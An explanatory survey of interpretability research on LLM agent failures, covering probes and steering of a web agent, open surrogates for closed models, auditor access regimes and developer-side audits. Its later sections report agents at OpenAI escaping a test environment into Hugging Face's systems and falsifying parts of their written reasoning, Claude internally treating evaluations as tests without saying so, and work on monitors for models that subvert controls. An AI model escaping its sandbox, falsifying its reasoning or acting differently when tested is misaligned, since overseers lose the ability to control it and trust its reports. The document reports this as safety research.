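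Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows that attention patterns can be a better guide to the labelled step than a small model's answer. The evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the models know the failing step but won't say it. The probes learned from labelled logs, so they may have learned where experts usually place the failing step, and the researchers also used labels to choose the locator heads. The link doesn't show that the model could use the locators' information by itself, because the researchers computed the vote and then pushed the model towards the corresponding number. A short program could have printed the result of the vote instead. Replay is still needed to test whether the labelled step caused the failure.

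### A web agent that invents page elements

Finding the decisive step does not explain why the model took it. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why a web agent running on Qwen2.5-7B often named page elements that were not in its list of possible actions. At each step, the agent received a task, a summary of a live web page, and the list. It had to write a short thought and then copy one action from the list. It named an unlisted element in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions. For example, when it had to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into an unlisted search box, although it could have clicked "Shop".

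In the later layers, the logit lens often showed words like "Search", "Find" and "Explore" as the most probable tokens in failed cases. Such words are common on websites but were missing from these lists. At layer 24, the top token was often the Chinese word for "search". The model may have been following a general strategy, planning to search before checking whether the page allowed it, but the logit lens alone cannot show that this plan caused the error.

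A probe applied to layer 18 at the end of the prompt could predict the error before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it scored a failed case higher than a valid one in 80% of such pairs. The signal was stronger by the time the model began the field that names the page element. At that point, the researchers steered the model at layer 17, using the direction another probe had learned at that layer. This corrected 85% of the errors and broke 7% of the valid actions.

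If those rates held for all the agent's actions, the share of invalid ones would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. That would be a large improvement, but an action counts as "corrected" if it is on the list, even if it is wrong for the task. The percentages also imply that the test had only 41 failed cases.

The early prediction, made at the end of the prompt, had an AUC of 0.80, but steering at that point corrected at most 41.5% of errors. The more successful repair came later, when the model had already written its thought and had that text as input. The repair also depended on how the prompt presented the actions. When the researchers replaced the original JSON list with a numbered one and used the same steering direction, the share of corrected errors fell from 85% to 58%.

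Attempts to find the responsible components did much worse. The best combination tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of errors and broke 2.4% of valid actions. Multiplying the output of a single MLP block by ten could make the model name missing elements, but this was a different kind of failure. The names were often meaningless strings, whereas in ordinary failures the model named plausible search boxes.

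### How a repair can work without an explanation

Steering can correct an error even when removing any single component does not. Suppose 20 components each add 0.2 to the score for "Search", and "Search" beats the best valid action by 3. Removing one component only lowers the lead to 2.8, so the error remains and each component looks unimportant. Together, however, they add 4 to the running sum. A probe can detect that total, and steering can subtract it. The failure can therefore be predicted from a reliable sign and repaired by intervening where it changes the outcome, without identifying which components caused it.

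The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they don't establish it. A combination the researchers didn't try might correct most of the errors, or different components might be responsible in different cases. The relevant part of the input certainly varied. When the researchers added noise to the list of actions, about half of the valid choices remained valid because the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history.

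Activation patching could test these possibilities, but it needs a pair of runs that differ in one controlled way. Failed and valid actions usually come from different pages, tasks and histories, so copying activity between them would change many things at once. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make closer pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen and rerunning the model. The model named a missing element in only 38% of cases. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the text of their pages had a similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same set of words.

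This divergence rules out direct comparisons of later steps, but some pairs of runs can still be compared at the first step. In the 38% of cases where deletion caused the error, both runs have the same page, task and history, so researchers could patch activity between them before either run acts. This would explain only part of the problem, because these errors occur after the agent's preferred action has disappeared. In the Tesla example, "Shop" was available, but the agent still tried to use a search box that wasn't listed.

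## Does a cause found in an open model hold for a closed one?

Aghzal and colleagues could probe and steer their web agent because anyone can download the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B. People whose agents run on Claude, GPT or Gemini can't do this. They can try to reproduce the failure in an open-weight model (a surrogate), find the cause there, and assume that the closed model fails for the same reason.

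A cause found in one model may not hold for another, even when both are open. Patching a single layer repaired most of the failures Han and colleagues studied in Llama-3, but none of those in Qwen2.5. Models can also rhyme equally well using different internal mechanisms. Chlenski and colleagues therefore measured how well results from one model predict results from another.

### A measurement that works through an API

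Their method uses the gap between two log-probabilities, like the one between "is" and "are" in the first section. The normalising term in softmax cancels out, which leaves the product of the final vector $z$ and the difference between the two tokens' stored vectors. For a question whose answer is "true" or "false",

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v.$$

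This number is called the log-odds. Since $v$ is fixed for a given model and question type, $\ell$ measures how far the last internal state extends in one direction. An outsider learns one number about a vector with thousands of entries, without seeing $z$ or $v$.

To get a causal measure, the experimenter deletes sentence $i$ from the prompt and asks again:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}) = (z - z') \cdot v,$$

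where $z'$ is the final vector without the sentence. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.2, so that $\ell = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Without the third sentence of the passage, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and $\ell \approx -0.41$. The sentence therefore moved the log-odds by about 1.79 towards "true". A deletion can also change the final vector a great deal without affecting the answer, if the change is at right angles to $v$.

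Some APIs return no probabilities. If the model answers in one word and the API samples at temperature one, the user can estimate the log-odds by asking many times and counting the answers:

$$\hat\ell = \ln\frac{n_{\text{true}}}{n_{\text{false}}}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{false}}}}.$$

With 100 requests for each version of the prompt, the estimated effect in the example would be about 1.79 with a standard error of 0.32, which is precise enough to detect the effect. The effect can't be estimated this way when the model gives the same answer every time.

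### How closely the models agreed

The main experiment used BoolQ, a benchmark of true-or-false questions about short passages. Chlenski and colleagues put 3,270 questions to 11 models and deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time, 27,516 sentences in total. They ran five models locally (four from the Qwen 2.5 series and Llama 3.1 8B) and used the other six through APIs. For each pair of models, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

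Across pairs of a local model and an API model, the median $r^2$ was 0.669 for the log-odds but 0.404 for the effects of deleting sentences, where it ranged from 0.031 to 0.555. Deleting single words instead lowered the median to 0.130.

Noise explains little of this disagreement. Across five repeats of the experiment, each API model's results were consistent enough that $r^2$ could have reached at least 0.91 for any pair. To measure how much agreement could arise without either model responding to the content, the researchers shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position, from questions where each model gave the same answers. The shuffled $r^2$ was 0.175, almost all of it from deleting the question, which pushes any model away from its answer. For sentences of the passage, the shuffled $r^2$ was 0.017, compared with 0.365 for the real open-to-closed pairs.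 The surrogates therefore provide information about which evidence a closed model uses, but they miss most of the variation.

A local model's attention explained almost none of the deletion effects in the API models, with a median of 0.001. Comparing attention only among the five local models would have given a much more optimistic picture, since their median agreement was 0.904. For each sentence, the researchers added up the attention it received from the last position, averaged over all heads and layers.

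This is partly because attention can't be negative, whereas deleting a sentence can push the answer either way. When the researchers ignored the direction of the effects, attention explained about 20% of the variation in their size, and about 14% for sentences in the passage. For those same sentences, the distance a deletion moved the surrogate's final vector explained 42.5%. An internal measurement of one model can therefore give some information about another, but similar attention is poor evidence that two models use a sentence in the same way.

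The gap between 0.669 and 0.404 is also less striking than it looks. If two models both give positive log-odds when the answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false", their results form two clusters, and $r^2$ will be high even if their confidence within each cluster is unrelated. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed. The table shows the medians for open-to-closed pairs.

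| Questions included | Log-odds | Effects of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.150 | 0.489 |

The gap mostly disappears in the second and third rows and reverses in the last two. Some of the reversal comes from keeping only correct answers, which restricts the log-odds to one sign, and a narrower range tends to lower $r^2$. Agreement on deletions remains low. But much of the agreement on answers comes from both models usually being right, so it would be misleading to say that they agree closely on answers and much less on reasons.

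### When the surrogate gets the question right

A surrogate may be reliable on some questions even if averages over thousands of questions don't show it. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such questions using Qwen 2.5 14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the sentence that most affected Qwen's answer also most affected GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Chance would give 29% agreement in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would give 63%.

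This ranking requires only the surrogate, so a user can tell in advance where the surrogate's explanation is more likely to hold. Ranking by Qwen's confidence did not help. The method works mainly when the answer is "true", since the passage often states the relevant fact in one sentence. A "false" answer may depend on something the passage doesn't mention, which deleting text cannot reveal.

If an open model doesn't make the same mistake as a closed one, it is a poor guide to the cause of that mistake. When a closed model got a question in the top third wrong and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models' most influential sentences matched in 66–80% of cases, depending on the closed model. When Qwen answered such a question correctly, they matched in only 40–49%, no better than on the remaining questions.

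These numbers may not generalise far. Three of the six "closed" models were Llama models whose weights are public, which the researchers used through an API because they lacked the computing power to run them. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were fully closed but are old by the standards of late 2026. The APIs also returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain, the other answer was sometimes missing, which made about 15% of GPT-4.1's deletion results unusable.

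The tasks were all classification with single-word answers. A long answer or an agent's run may have no obvious pair of tokens to compare. Most importantly, deletions only show which parts of the input a model depends on. Two models could depend on the same sentence but process it in different layers and in different ways, so even an $r^2$ of 1 would not show that they share a mechanism.

### What would justify a transfer

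Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate at the level of the claim one wants to make about the target. Three kinds of evidence would help support a claim about the cause of a failure.

Both models should make the same mistake on the same inputs. One shared wrong answer is weak evidence of a shared cause, particularly on a true-or-false question. If the open model fails on 20% of items and the closed one on 10%, unrelated errors would coincide on 2% of items, so the overlap has to be clearly larger than that. Shared errors can be rare, as in the experiment by Tan, Sun and colleagues, where Llama-3.1-70B seldom repeated Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. A large overlap could also mean that the answer key is wrong.

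The models should also respond alike when the input changes. Suppose an open model and a closed one both write "are" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". If replacing "left" with "fled" corrects the verb in both, and replacing "dogs" with "cats" corrects it in neither, a common cause becomes more plausible. Even models from the same company may not respond alike. On a different benchmark, the log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely, with an $r^2$ of 0.84, but the changes in log-odds after switching to ten other system prompts had an $r^2$ of only 0.095.

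Finally, the internal finding should lead to a prediction about the closed model that doesn't also follow from rival explanations. If patching shows that the open model took "left" to mean "remained", the researcher can predict that the closed model will write "is" after "There were 5 dogs but 1 left", which a model that defaults to "are" would not do. The researcher should record the prediction before testing it, and repeat the test enough times to estimate how often the closed model writes "is".

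Researchers can practise this on open models, where they can check the answer. They could find a cause in Qwen, use it to predict how Llama will behave, and then patch Llama to see whether the cause is the same. If confirmed predictions usually went with a shared cause, researchers would have more reason to trust such predictions as evidence about a closed model. Chlenski and colleagues name activation patching as a natural extension of their work.

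Even if the transferred explanation passes all these tests, the closed model could have a different mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. The explanation would still be the best available, and often good enough to choose a repair to try.

A successful test also applies only to the version tested. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeats, but the deletion effects correlated at only 0.925 with those measured about two months earlier, because the served model had changed. Anyone relying on a surrogate should rerun the comparison when the provider updates the model.

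### Who can look inside a closed model

An investigator can examine the closed model itself instead of a surrogate, but only with the developer's cooperation. The tests they can run depend on the kind of access they have.

| Access | Tests it permits |
|---|---|
| Text through an API | Repeating, rewording and deleting parts of the prompt |
| Text and token probabilities | The same, with log-odds from a single request |
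| Internal measurements through a restricted interface | Probes and patches that the developer permits |
| Work on the developer's premises | Anything within the agreed scope, sometimes including training records |
| Downloaded weights | Any measurement or change inside the model, but not in the software around it |

In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than API access. Access to the weights would let them attack the model more effectively, interpret its activity and fine-tune it, while documents and training data would help them trace problems to their source. The paper also discussed restricted interfaces, secure research sites and legal agreements as ways to limit the risk of leaks.

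Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some serious problems arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to get this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices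 on company equipment.

OpenAI followed in November with a programme involving four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

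Developers have reasons to limit what outsiders can see and publish. Anthropic says some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes, and disclosure periods for publication.

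These safeguards can also hide gaps in the evidence. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which should help readers judge what its team could not examine.

The law does not give outside researchers a general right to access a closed model's internals. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, agree to have independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. But signing is voluntary, and a company may provide access through an API. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request deeper technical access, including source code, for itself or for experts it appoints, but someone investigating a failure can't use that power.

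Investigators who work on site may not be able to take internal measurements either. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained passages that the agents had successfully falsified, all on a small scale. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could therefore reconstruct much of what happened, but they could not test a suspected cause inside the model.

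### What developers can find in their own models

A developer with full access can sometimes trace a failure much further. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a vector of internal activity $h$ into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description:

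$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat h.$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$. This is harder when a description leaves out important information, so the descriptions tend to become more informative. However, training does not directly reward them for being true. The researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

During the audit, Claude sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that the method helped trace this to malformed examples in the fine-tuning data. From outside, the fault would have looked much like the stray Thai and Chinese characters of 2025, which came from a misconfigured server. An open surrogate would probably have shown neither fault, because its training data and servers would have been different.

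The same audit looked for cases in which Claude internally represented a situation as a test without saying so in its text. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that Claude represented the situation as a test more than 5% of the time, compared with 4% in ordinary use. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned it in writing. The rates also moved in the predicted direction when the researchers steered the model or made the tests more realistic, which is better evidence than the descriptions alone.

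Reading a model's internal activity is becoming more important because its written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic also investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions.

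These needs have changed the team's goals. It used to aim mainly for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and now focuses more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Henry quotes the DeepMind team as writing that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

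Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Henry thinks one reason nobody read the model's activity in the OpenAI incident is that the tools for analyzing such an episode are still at an early stage.
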